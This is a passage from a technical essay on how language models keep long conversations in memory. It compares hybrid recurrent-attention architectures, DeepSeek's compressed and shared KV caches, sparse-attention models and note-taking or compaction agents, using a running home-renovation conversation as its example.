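Kimi Linear had the best average, although full attention narrowly beat it on three of the eight tests. So replacing three quarters of the attention layers didn't make the model worse at long texts overall. It is less clear that the recurrent state made it better. The last two rows differ only in how the full-attention layers encode token order. In the standard version of Kimi Linear they don't encode it, and the KDA layers do so instead. With rotary encoding, the usual method, the hybrid scored slightly below full attention.

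This suggests that the KDA layers track order and recent text, while the attention layers search all the earlier text. If so, Kimi Linear would answer the question about the stove mainly from its KV cache, and its good scores would be weak evidence of how much a fixed-size memory can hold.

### Qwen and Nemotron

Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, uses a similar mixture. Its Qwen3-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. Lynskey covers this layout in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Qwen3-Next was a preview of Qwen 3.5, which came out in February 2026. The small model that Batitskaia tested on a nursery rhyme belongs to this family. The head that picked out "lamb" was in the twelfth layer, which is a full-attention layer if every fourth layer is one.

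Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, uses Mamba-2 for most of the layers that carry information between tokens. It also has attention layers at selected points because Mamba-2 struggles to retrieve precise information from distant text, according to The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. On RULER with a million tokens, Nemotron 3 Super scored 91.75% and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 91.33%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has no recurrent layers, scored 22.30%. That low score is weak evidence for hybrids because OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b for contexts of about 131,000 tokens, far fewer than the test used.

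The near tie between the two hybrids is more informative. Mamba-2 lacks the delta rule and failed the Kimi team's recall tests, yet a hybrid built mostly from it did about as well at a million tokens as one built from Gated DeltaNet. The most likely explanation is again that the attention layers do most of the retrieving, but this is a guess because the two models differ in many other ways.

### MiniMax goes back to full attention

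The Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid early and then gave it up. Its M1 model, from June 2025, used full attention in one layer out of eight and a simple form of linear attention in the others. M2, released that October, uses full attention in every layer. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that, according to the company, linear attention seemed to work on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

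For long conversations, this is the most worrying evidence against hybrids because it comes from a company that had already built and released one. It also shows that standard tests can miss a weakness that appears in use. But M1's share of attention layers was half that of Kimi Linear, and its linear layers had no delta rule. In the Kimi team's comparison, seven recurrent layers per attention layer did worse than three. MiniMax's experience may therefore reflect that particular mixture more than hybrids in general. Still, the company also kept full attention in M2.5, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates to February 2026.

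Hybrids also make prompt caching harder. A KV cache has a separate entry for every token, so a server can reuse the entries for the opening text that two prompts share. If the woman, at turn 100, edits her message from turn 50, the entries for turns 1 to 49 are still valid. A recurrent state has no separate entries, and by turn 100 the model has overwritten it tens of thousands of times, so the server can go back to turn 49 only if it saved a copy there. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for a later hybrid, acknowledges that KDA "poses new challenges for conventional prefix caching". Moonshot contributed its own solution to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The company reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache, so the problem is evidently solvable.

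### The leading open models of late 2026

Moonshot has since used the Kimi Linear design in its largest models. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a window of 1,048,576 tokens. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. If each of the 96 heads in a KDA layer has a matrix of 128 by 128, the whole recurrent state holds about 109 million numbers, or 0.2 GB at 16 bits each, however long the conversation runs.

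Whatever went wrong at MiniMax, Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro shows that a model with recurrent states in three quarters of its layers can compete near the top. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, from October 2026, as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial phase. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could download its weights by early November. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 was also three points behind the leader when it launched in July.

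Linear-attention layers appeared in 29% of the new models added to hfviewer, a site that catalogues model architectures, in the quarter when K3 came out, up from almost none a year earlier. But one leading model, DeepSeek-V4.1, has no recurrent layers of this kind. It uses compressed sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selected part of a compressed cache, as the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

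K3's recurrent state also doesn't preserve a conversation between requests. Moonshot tells developers to send back every earlier reply in full, including the model's reasoning. The state reduces the work of reading and writing text, but the transcript is still the record of the conversation.

### A shorter window and a better memory

The large hybrids can always use their attention layers to answer a question about turn 3. Cabannes and colleagues studied a hybrid without this option. Half of its layers use xLSTM, a recurrent design with a gated matrix, and half use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the tokens just before it. Neither kind of layer needs more memory as the conversation grows. Information from much earlier in the conversation has to come through the recurrent state.

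The models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of about 16,000 tokens, with sliding windows ranging from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The model with the longest window had the lowest perplexity, 2.523 against 2.551 for the shortest. But on RULER's retrieval tasks, averaged over all lengths, the model with the 128-token window scored about 34%, against 18% for the one with the 2,048-token window. In the simplest of these tasks, at 131,000 tokens, models with shorter windows found the hidden item about 30% of the time, while the model with the longest window almost never found it.

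A model learns to use its recurrent state only when attention can't reach the information it needs. In most training text, the information needed to predict the next token is within the last 2,048 tokens. Sliding-window attention is more precise than a recurrent state over that range, so the model with the 2,048-token window relied on attention and never learned to carry information further. With a 128-token window, the information was often out of reach, so the recurrent layers had to learn to carry it.

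The researchers then tried to keep the benefits of both windows by switching at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens from one training batch to the next, and using only the long window for the last tenth of training. The resulting model had the best perplexity of all the hybrids, 2.502, and retrieved about as well as the model with the short window. The method also worked at 7 billion parameters and required no extra memory, which makes it one of the more useful results for anyone who wants a fixed-size memory to work.

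There are two reasons for caution. A comparable model with full attention had a perplexity of 2.431, well below that of any hybrid. And the advantage of short windows was clearest in artificial retrieval tasks. On BABILong, which hides facts in the text of books and asks questions that require reasoning about them, the model with the short window scored 4.7%, against 7.3% for the long window and 9.4% for random switching. With Gated DeltaNet in place of xLSTM, the long window did best, with 9.0% against 7.2% for switching. All of these scores are too low for any of the models to be trusted with the renovation conversation.

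Cabannes and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found the same effect when they combined sliding windows with full attention. A longer sliding window made the model worse at retrieving distant information through its full-attention layers. If a precise short-range mechanism can keep a model from learning to use a long-range one, full attention over the whole text might do even more to keep the recurrent layers in models like Kimi K3 from learning to remember. The problem would go unnoticed in ordinary use because the attention layers would supply the answer.

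### How far a hybrid postpones the problem

A hybrid's KV cache still grows by a fixed amount with every token, as SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, says of K3's full-attention layers. The amount is smaller than in a model that uses full attention throughout, because fewer layers add to the cache. If Llama 2 70B had kept a cache in only a quarter of its layers, it would have needed about 12 GB for the 299 turns before the question about the stove, instead of the 49 GB its original design would have needed. It would have reached 49 GB at around turn 1,200.

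Cutting the cache to a quarter therefore makes room for a conversation four times as long, as quadrupling the available memory would. This helps a lot in practice, since most conversations end long before turn 1,200. But it doesn't resolve Filipek's objection, because the total work in the remaining attention layers still grows with the square of the conversation's length.

K3's million-token window still fills up eventually, and Moonshot sometimes compacts the history before it does. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 scored 90.4 with its full window and 91.2 when compaction began at 300,000 tokens.

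## The case for longer windows made cheaper

A hybrid model saves memory by keeping a growing cache in only some of its layers. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead lets almost every layer use the whole text but stores much less for each token. By turn 300, the renovation conversation would have filled 49 GB at Llama 2's rate, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 133 MB for the same text. That is less than the recurrent state of Kimi K3, which takes about 0.2 GB from the first turn, and V4.1-Flash's cache wouldn't overtake it until around turn 490. The comparison favors DeepSeek because K3 is five times as large, but a growing memory can evidently stay smaller than a fixed-size one for hundreds of turns.

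The best argument for large windows is therefore that the cache grows so slowly that few conversations would last long enough for its size to matter. Because the cache keeps a full record of the conversation, the model can select what to read after it receives the question.

three.dev traces how DeepSeek has reduced every factor in the formula for the size of the cache.

| Model | Cache for a million tokens | Main change |
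|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 68.6 GB | Smaller entries, shared by all heads |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 46.9 GB | Fewer bytes per number, plus an indexer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 3.4 GB | Fewer entries than tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 GB | Caches shared between layers, 4-bit numbers |

### Reading only part of the cache

Even with a small cache, ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Sparse attention avoids most of this work by using only a selected part of the cache. In DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, each token attends to 2,048 earlier tokens, however long the text is.

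A small component called the lightning indexer does the selecting. Besides the main cache entry, each token leaves a short index key. When a new token arrives, the indexer compares it with all the index keys and passes the best matches on to the attention layer. In symbols, the score of an earlier entry s is

score(s) = Σₕ wₕ · ReLU(qₕ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is the index key, and each indexer head h has its own query qₕ and weight wₕ. ReLU turns negative matches into zeros. The indexer still scores every entry, but each score takes little computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later and larger model, the indexer has 64 heads and keys of 128 numbers, while the main attention has 128 heads and entries of 512 numbers. Scoring an entry therefore takes about a sixteenth of the multiplications that reading it would, and the indexer does these multiplications with 4-bit numbers.

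The indexer can pick the wrong entries, and the model then answers without the right ones. But skipped entries stay in the cache, so the indexer may still select them for the next token, which has a different query. When Filipek's gate overwrites the width of the stairs, that width is lost for the rest of the conversation.

### Merging neighbouring tokens

V3.2 stores an entry for every token in every layer. DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in April 2026, merges neighbouring tokens so it stores fewer entries than tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two kinds of layer that alternate through most of the model. Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens and uses an indexer to choose among them. Heavily compressed attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens, few enough that each new token can attend to all of them.

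Suppose the woman's message on turn 3 contains the four tokens "stairs are 71 centimetres". For each token, the layer computes a vector c of 512 numbers and a matching set of 512 weights s. A softmax makes the weights for each of the 512 positions add up to one across the tokens, and the merged entry is the weighted sum:

entry = s₁ ⊙ c₁ + s₂ ⊙ c₂ + s₃ ⊙ c₃ + s₄ ⊙ c₄

Each position has its own weights, so the model can take some of the 512 numbers mostly from "71" and others mostly from "stairs", which preserves more than a plain average would. In compressed sparse attention, the sum covers eight tokens, the group of four and the four before it, so neighbouring entries overlap. The merged vector serves as both key and value, so the model doesn't have to store them separately.

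A token can't attend to an entry that contains later tokens, so it can't use the merged entry for its own group. V4 therefore gives each layer a sliding window of unmerged entries for the last 128 tokens. The window also preserves the detail of recent text, which usually matters most for predicting the next word.

At turn 300, the 149,500 tokens of history are compressed to about 37,400 entries in each layer with compressed sparse attention and 1,170 in each layer with heavily compressed attention. Turn 3 accounts for 125 entries in each sparse layer and about four in each heavily compressed layer. For each token in the question about the stove, the model selects and reads 1,024 entries in a sparse layer and reads all 1,170 in a heavily compressed one. In both types of layer, it also reads the last 128 tokens.

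### The savings at a million tokens

The vLLM team calculated what this does to the cache. With 16-bit numbers, a layer with compressed sparse attention stores 512 numbers for the entry and 128 for its index key, or 1,280 bytes per four tokens. This comes to 320 bytes per token. A heavily compressed layer needs only 8. V4-Pro has about 30 layers of each kind:

30 × 320 + 31 × 8 = 9,848 bytes per token

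V4 would need 9.62 GiB of memory for a window of 1,048,576 tokens, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like V3.2 with the same number of layers. In practice, V4 keeps most of the stored values in 8 or 4 bits, which roughly halves its total. Nearly all of the memory goes to the layers that merge four tokens at a time, so even merging whole paragraphs in the other layers would save little more.

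DeepSeek's own estimates for a million tokens compare both V4 models with V3.2:

| Model | Computation per new token | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

V4-Pro saves less computation than memory partly because it is a larger model. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, against 37 billion in V3.2, and the computation for those parameters is the same at any context length. V4-Flash uses 13 billion. V3.2 was also already efficient. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size it would be in a common design with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers, like that of Llama 2 70B.

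### One cache for many layers

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, saves memory mainly by sharing caches between layers. The first two of its 40 layers use only a sliding window. The other 38 can all read distant text, but only four of them store a cache for it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the other 18 layers in the lower half of the model form three groups of six. The first layer in each group stores entries and selects among them, and the other five reuse both the entries and the selection. All 20 layers in the upper half share a single cache. Every layer still forms its own queries, so different layers can take different information from the same entries.

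DeepSeek also stores the shared entries as 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers has its own one-byte scaling factor. DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding in place so the model could adapt to it, and reports that the rounding barely hurt performance.

The size of the cache follows from these choices. The 512 numbers of an entry take 256 bytes and their scaling factors take 32. The index key takes another 68 bytes, which makes 356 in total. The three lower caches hold one entry for every two tokens, and the upper cache holds one for every token:

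3 × 356 / 2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take 890 MB, and the sliding windows add a fixed few megabytes. DeepSeek (2026) told developers that the new model's cache needs a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's cache needed.

The shared upper cache also saves computation during prefill. Its entries come from the output of layer 20, so all but the last 128 tokens of a prompt need to pass through only the lower half of the model. V4.1-Flash therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token to process the prompt and 16 billion to generate output.

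### What still grows with the conversation

In V4, every indexer searches the entire text for each new token. In the upper half of V4.1-Flash, only the first of the five indexers does this. It chooses the 512 entries that its own layer will read and also picks the 2,048 most promising blocks of eight entries. The other four indexers choose from these 16,384 entries. DeepSeek calls this a hierarchical indexer. The lower half doesn't use it, so each of the three indexers there searches its whole cache.

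The table shows how much work one new token takes at turn 300 and at turn 2,000, when the conversation reaches a million tokens.

| | Turn 300 | Turn 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for distant text | 133 MB | 890 MB |
| Entries scored by the four full searches | 374,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Entries scored by each later indexer | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Distant entries read by each layer | 512 | 512 |
| Recent tokens read by each layer | 128 | 128 |

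Storage and the computation for the full searches still grow in proportion to the length of the text, while everything else stays constant. The full searches add very little to the total computation. DeepSeek calculates that going from 4,000 tokens to a million, 256 times as many, adds only a quarter to the computation for each token of a reply. For a user waiting for an answer, this is almost as good as a fixed-size memory.

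Filipek's objection still holds in principle, because the total work of the full searches grows with the square of the conversation's length, though with a very small coefficient. The searches would account for most of the computation at a hundred million tokens, but at 500 tokens per turn, the woman and her model would need 200,000 turns to reach that length.

### Compression before the question arrives

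DeepSeek's savings come partly from discarding information, as a fixed-size memory's do. V4 loses some when it merges four tokens into one entry, long before the question about the stove is asked. Heavily compressed attention loses much more, because about four entries have to represent all of turn 3. If the 71 is lost in the merging, no later query can recover it.

A slot or a recurrent state has to hold the entire conversation, and each later turn writes over it. A merged entry holds 512 numbers about a handful of tokens and never changes once the model has written it. The quarrel with the electrician, for example, gets its own entries. Information is therefore lost only once, when the text is new, and the loss doesn't get worse between turn 3 and turn 300. The drawback is that the number of entries keeps growing.

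The sliding window is itself a fixed-size memory. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the window and the tokens still waiting to be merged to a state-space model, because together they take up the same space however long the context is and depend only on the current position. V4 therefore combines a small, exact memory of recent text with a growing, compressed memory of everything else.

DeepSeek has since moved away from heavy merging. V4.1-Flash has no heavily compressed layers, merges only two tokens at a time in its lower half, and merges none in its upper half. Its cache is still much smaller than V4-Flash's because 4-bit storage and sharing between layers save more memory than the extra entries take up. The most efficient design so far therefore keeps a separate entry for every token in at least one cache, which should help with exact details such as a measurement. DeepSeek presents the change as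 a simplification, though, so it doesn't prove that merging had harmed V4's recall.

Sharing also has risks. If the first indexer in the upper half omits the block with the stairs from its 16,384 candidates, no other layer in that half can read it for that token. DeepSeek hasn't seen any systematic loss of ability, but it acknowledges that selection errors could still hurt the model in cases outside its tests.

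### How accurate the cheaper windows are

DeepSeek's published results support the view that a model can lose most of its cache without getting worse at long texts. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, V3.2 scored 40.2 before its final training stages. V4-Flash scored 44.7 with 7% of V3.2's cache, and V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 with about a quarter of V4-Flash's. Both Flash models also had newer training data, so their higher scores aren't due to architecture alone. V4-Pro scored higher than all three, at 51.5. DeepSeek has nevertheless begun to replace it with V4.1-Flash, which is cheaper and better at many other tasks.

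Retrieval in a long conversation is closer to the question about the stairs. On MRCR, which uses nearly identical requests, V4-Pro's accuracy depends heavily on context length. For the version with eight such requests, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores, read off DeepSeek's chart, that stay above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fall to 0.59 at a million. DeepSeek describes retrieval as very stable up to 128,000 tokens and acknowledges a decline after that. The renovation conversation is still within the range of good retrieval at turn 300 but is beyond it at turn 2,000.

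DeepSeek also lists a score of 83.5 for V4-Pro as "MRCR 1M", which is hard to reconcile with 0.59 unless the higher figure also averages in shorter texts. The same list has 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models ranked in the same order on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use, with 71.7 for Claude, 62.0 for V4-Pro and 53.8 for Gemini.

All of these V4-Pro scores come from its most thorough reasoning mode, which writes at length before answering. Without reasoning, its score drops from 83.5 to 44.7 on "MRCR 1M" and from 62.0 to 35.6 on CorpusQA. The cache is the same in both cases, so when the model failed without reasoning, the text it needed was often in the window and available to the indexer. For someone who wants a fast answer about a stove, this failure may matter more than the size of the window.

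These results show that compact storage doesn't guarantee good recall, but they don't show that compression causes the decline with length, since DeepSeek didn't test the same model with an uncompressed cache. Evidence from long tasks is more encouraging. When DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash by reinforcement learning on computer tasks, raising the maximum context to a million tokens continued to improve its results on very long tasks, so the model evidently made some use of the extra room, at least in that setting.

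### Keeping the cache on disk

A smaller cache is also easier to keep between turns. GPU memory is expensive, so DeepSeek moves the caches of idle conversations to disk and reads them back when the user returns. V4.1-Flash's 133 MB cache for the renovation conversation would be a small file on an ordinary laptop.

Each sliding window holds only 128 tokens, but every layer has its own, and they aren't merged or shared. V4 saved copies of them at the end of each prompt and each reply, and these took up nearly half of the disk cache. V4.1-Flash keeps them in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then deletes them. If the user comes back later, the model rebuilds them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. An exact reconstruction would need 128 more tokens for each layer, because every layer's window depends on the one below. DeepSeek reports that the approximation has almost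 no effect on the quality of the replies.

Prices reflect the savings. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports off-peak prices of $0.003 per million input tokens with the cache and $0.15 without it. At turn 300, the woman's history would cost less than a twentieth of a cent if cached and about two cents if not.

DeepSeek guarantees that it will keep the main cache for at least 72 hours. Renovations move slowly, so the woman might not write again for a week, and the server may then have to process the whole history from the text. That would cost two cents for a conversation that has run for months, which is hardly a scaling problem, at least for the person paying.

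### The windows on offer in late 2026

The leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, have context windows of about a million tokens. DeepSeek also offers a million, as does Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

Memory alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek stopped there. At 890 bytes per token, a window of ten million tokens would take 8.9 GB, a ninth of one H100's memory. One likely reason is training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens at first and moved to a million only for the last quarter of its initial training. Another reason may be the decline in V4-Pro's retrieval at a million tokens, since a larger window is of little use if the model can't find things in it.

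DeepSeek's V4 doesn't use all of its context window, either. In ordinary conversations without tools, it discards its reasoning from earlier turns whenever the user sends a new message. DeepSeek says this keeps the context concise and that old reasoning is of limited benefit in those conversations. Every fixed-size memory requires the same kind of choice about what to keep, but on a larger scale.

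### Four million tokens

On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a model with a window of four million tokens, enough for 8,000 turns of 500 tokens each. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) describes another form of sparse attention. DeepSeek's indexer searches the whole text for each token, so its total work grows with the square of the length. Subquadratic claims that the work of both selection and attention in Savant grows only linearly, which would make the computation per token constant. According to the company, an attention layer in Savant reading four million tokens does 575 times less computation than ordinary attention would.

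The timings are roughly consistent with this. Savant produces its first token after 10.28 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45.00 seconds with four million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, while purely quadratic growth would make it take sixteen times as long. These are long waits for a conversation, but with prompt caching a model would have to process the text only once.

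Savant scored 92.6% on RULER's thirteen tasks at four million tokens. That is remarkable if it holds up, since V4-Pro already struggles at a million, though the two scores come from different tests. RULER's hidden facts are often easy to tell apart from the surrounding text, whereas a renovation conversation, with its many widths and heights, is more like MRCR. Savant scored 68% on LongBench-V2, which requires more reasoning. The company reported all of these figures itself, and its comparison table has no other model's RULER score at four million tokens.

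Linear computation wouldn't stop memory from growing. Subquadratic says that Savant can access information from anywhere in its context, so it presumably stores something for each part of the text. If its selection works as described, Savant has removed the squared term from Filipek's calculation, whereas DeepSeek only made that term small. Savant still needs a limit on conversation length.

### What a 50-million-token window can attend to

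Windows can be much larger if the word no longer means what a model can attend to at once. In *Real Long-Term Memory for AI*, Schelpe (2026) describes a "50-million-token window" for two of Google's open Gemma 4 models. His company, Corbenic AI, makes the software, which divides the text into 3,125 blocks of 16,000 tokens, has the model process each block, and saves the resulting keys and values to disk. It can load any block back into GPU memory on request.

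In 100 tests at different depths, the software restored the right block every time. Loading took 0.27 seconds with the smaller model and 0.35 with the larger one, about three to four times faster than processing the text again. The time hardly depended on how long ago the model had read the block. Schelpe hid a record with a four-digit code in each tested block, along with decoys in the same format. The smaller model returned the right code 82 times out of 100 and the larger one 98 times.

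But the model attends to only one block at a time. It can't compare a fact in block 5 with one in block 2,000, and its actual window remains about 16,000 tokens. The system also doesn't search for the right block, as Schelpe makes clear. The renovation conversation at turn 300 would fill ten blocks, with the stairs in the first. If another program selected block 1 for the question about the stove, the model could probably answer it. If the woman asked for a list of every measurement she had mentioned, the model would have to go through all ten blocks separately, and something else would have to combine the results.

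The experiment is more useful as a measure of how much storage long contexts need. Fifty million tokens, or 100,000 turns of conversation at 500 tokens per turn, took 1.86 TB for the smaller model and 6.25 TB for the larger one. At V4.1-Flash's rate, the same text would take 44.5 GB, which would fit in the memory of a single H100, though not alongside the model's weights.

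## The case for written notes and search

Schelpe's software can restore any block of a 50-million-token text, but something else has to work out which block the model needs. Some researchers think a model with good notes and good search needs neither a huge window nor a learned vector memory. The model works from a short text of bounded length, and the full record stays on disk. The notes on the renovation might include the line "back stairs 71 cm wide". If they don't, the model can search for the woman's original message.

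Notes without the stored record are a fixed-size memory and have the same problem as Filipek's slots, because the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. Storing the record removes that problem if the model searches for the right thing.

### Reading millions of tokens with a page of notes

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, tested how well notes work without search. They gave two small Qwen2.5 models a window of about 8,000 tokens and had them answer questions about much longer texts. At each step, the model reads the question, its notes and the next 5,000 tokens of the text, then rewrites the notes in at most 1,024 tokens. The program then discards those 5,000 tokens of text. At the end, the model answers using only the question and its notes. A text of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 steps, each requiring about the same amount of computation.

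Yu and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning to take useful notes. For each question, a model made 16 attempts at reading the whole text. An attempt earned a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training compared it with the average of the group:

advantage = R − mean(R₁, …, R₁₆)

Every version of the notes from an attempt receives the same advantage. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, all the notes from those four count as 0.75 better than average, and the model becomes more likely to write notes like them. The training texts were at most 60,000 tokens long, or about twelve steps.

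The main test used 128 questions, each requiring facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with those articles hidden among unrelated ones. The table gives the percentage of questions that models with 14 billion parameters answered correctly.

| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained notes | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Whole text in a million-token window | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
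| Search for the eight best-matching articles | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |

The collapse of the long-window model matters less now, because that model dates from early 2025. In the last row, an ordinary search, with no special training for the model that reads the results, nearly matched the trained notes up to 896,000 tokens. The gap was also small on a second set of shorter documents, where the best search setup with the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3, against 51.0 for the notes. *MemAgent* lists the search average as 39.4, but 47.3 is the correct average of the five scores behind that figure.

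### How a single block of notes loses things

Notes can fail because the model never writes the answer down or because it later loses what it wrote. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, measured these two failures separately in a version of MemAgent without the reinforcement learning. The length of the text hardly affected how often the model wrote the answer down, but the answer stayed in the notes much less often in longer texts. Of the answers it wrote down, 58% were still in the notes at the end of a 112,000-token text, compared with 26.5% at the end of an 896,000-token text.

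The model rewrites the whole block of notes at every step, so it can lose information each time. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model had to find where a singer's former employer has its headquarters. By step 60, the notes had filled up with irrelevant material. At step 289, the model found that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai and added this to the end of the notes, where the length limit cut it off. It didn't learn that the singer had worked for Tata until step 433, too late to recover the city.

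Li and colleagues split the notes into four blocks, keeping the total at 4,096 tokens, and had the model rewrite only the least recently updated block at each step. At 896,000 tokens, the notes preserved 74% of the answers, up from 26.5%, and accuracy rose from 21.6% to 49.7%. Sixteen smaller blocks preserved 96% of the answers, but accuracy was only 51.6%, perhaps because each block had little room. Eight blocks gave the highest accuracy, 55.5%. The model did worse when it chose which block to rewrite than when it followed the fixed rotation.

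Splitting the notes helps, but training seems to help more. Yu and colleagues' trained model scored 75.8% at the same length with a single block a quarter of the size. Some models also need the split less than others. Without such training, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters retained 78% of its answers in a single block, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b retained 36%.

### Taking notes before the question

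In both experiments, the model receives the question at every step, so from the first chunk it can look for a headquarters and ignore nearly everything else. On turn 3 of the renovation conversation, nobody has mentioned a stove, so the model has no question about one to guide what it keeps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that current memories of this kind are specific to one question.

The program could wait until turn 300 and then run the whole history through the model with the question about the stove. That would take 30 steps, or roughly 40 seconds at the speed Li and colleagues measured on one Nvidia A100 processor. The next question would require another full pass. This is a reasonable way to read a long document once, but it involves the rereading that Filipek objects to.

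Even when a model can see the question, it can misjudge what matters. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the question was "Where is Mary?" The model noted that Mary had moved to the hallway, which was the right answer, but decided that this was out of place in the surrounding text and dropped it four steps later. A model taking notes on a conversation has to make judgments like this about everything the user mentions, without knowing what it will be asked later.

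### One action per context

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) make the boldest argument for short notes. They studied agents, which are models that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. An agent normally keeps every command and result in its context. In the most extreme version of their method, the model receives the task and a written description of the current state, issues one command, reads the result and updates the description. The program then starts a new context for the next command, keeping only the task and the updated description.

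They tested this on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and test | Full history | One action per context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 82.4 |
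| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 84.3 |

GPT 5.6 Sol solved only three fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench when it worked from notes that it rewrote after every command, so a strong model can evidently do this work from notes. But the tasks may not have needed a long context. With the full history, the median task reached only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, although the longest reached 130,000 to 200,000. With one action per context, the median was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

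The method also depends on a model that writes good notes. Belcak and colleagues tested five open models with a milder version, which summarizes the history whenever it reaches a set length. With contexts limited to 16,000 tokens, all five solved fewer SWE-bench problems than with the full history. Qwen 3 Coder Next's solve rate fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that little room remained for work between summaries.

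In speed tests, models wrote faster with shorter contexts. On a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for running models locally, several open models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts tested as at the shortest. On fully loaded H100 servers, reducing the window from 256,000 tokens to 16,000 multiplied the number of tokens written per second by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

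These figures measure how fast a model writes, but a model that writes summaries also has to produce more tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol produced 3.1 million tokens on SWE-bench Verified with the full history and 5.3 million with the tightest limit, so the time to finish a task would fall by less than the time per token. The gain should also be smaller for a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose computation per token grows very little with context length.

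### From coding to conversation

Coding is an unusually easy case for notes. The program stays on disk, so an agent can reopen a file if its notes left something out, or rerun a test to see the error message. The task is also fixed from the start, and Belcak and colleagues found that the best summaries include a nearly word-for-word copy of it. They describe these summaries as briefs for the remaining work, which preserve accuracy better than an even-handed account of what has happened so far.

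In the renovation, the woman's message is the only record of the stairs' width, and the remaining work depends on what she asks next. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that summaries for work with a human in the loop have to allow for anything the person's feedback might lead to, and that in practice these summaries can lose the user's preferences.

Their closest test to a conversation is τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. They used only the milder method on it. Summarizing at 6,000 to 12,000 tokens left Claude Opus 4.5 within 1.1 percentage points of its original 79.3%, and GPT 5.6 Sol did as well or slightly better. This is encouraging for short service calls, but it is weak evidence that a model would retain a detail from three months ago, because each conversation concerns a single customer's request and the model can look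 up the customer's records again.

### Compaction in chat and coding products

The milder method is compaction, which many products already use. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary of the conversation on the server. A developer can request this at any time or set a token count that triggers it, and can keep the most recent turns word for word. According to AWS's *Compaction*, the server drops everything before the summary on later requests. Docker's agent software compacts by default when a conversation fills 90% of the window. With a 200,000-token window, the renovation conversation would reach that point at about turn 360.

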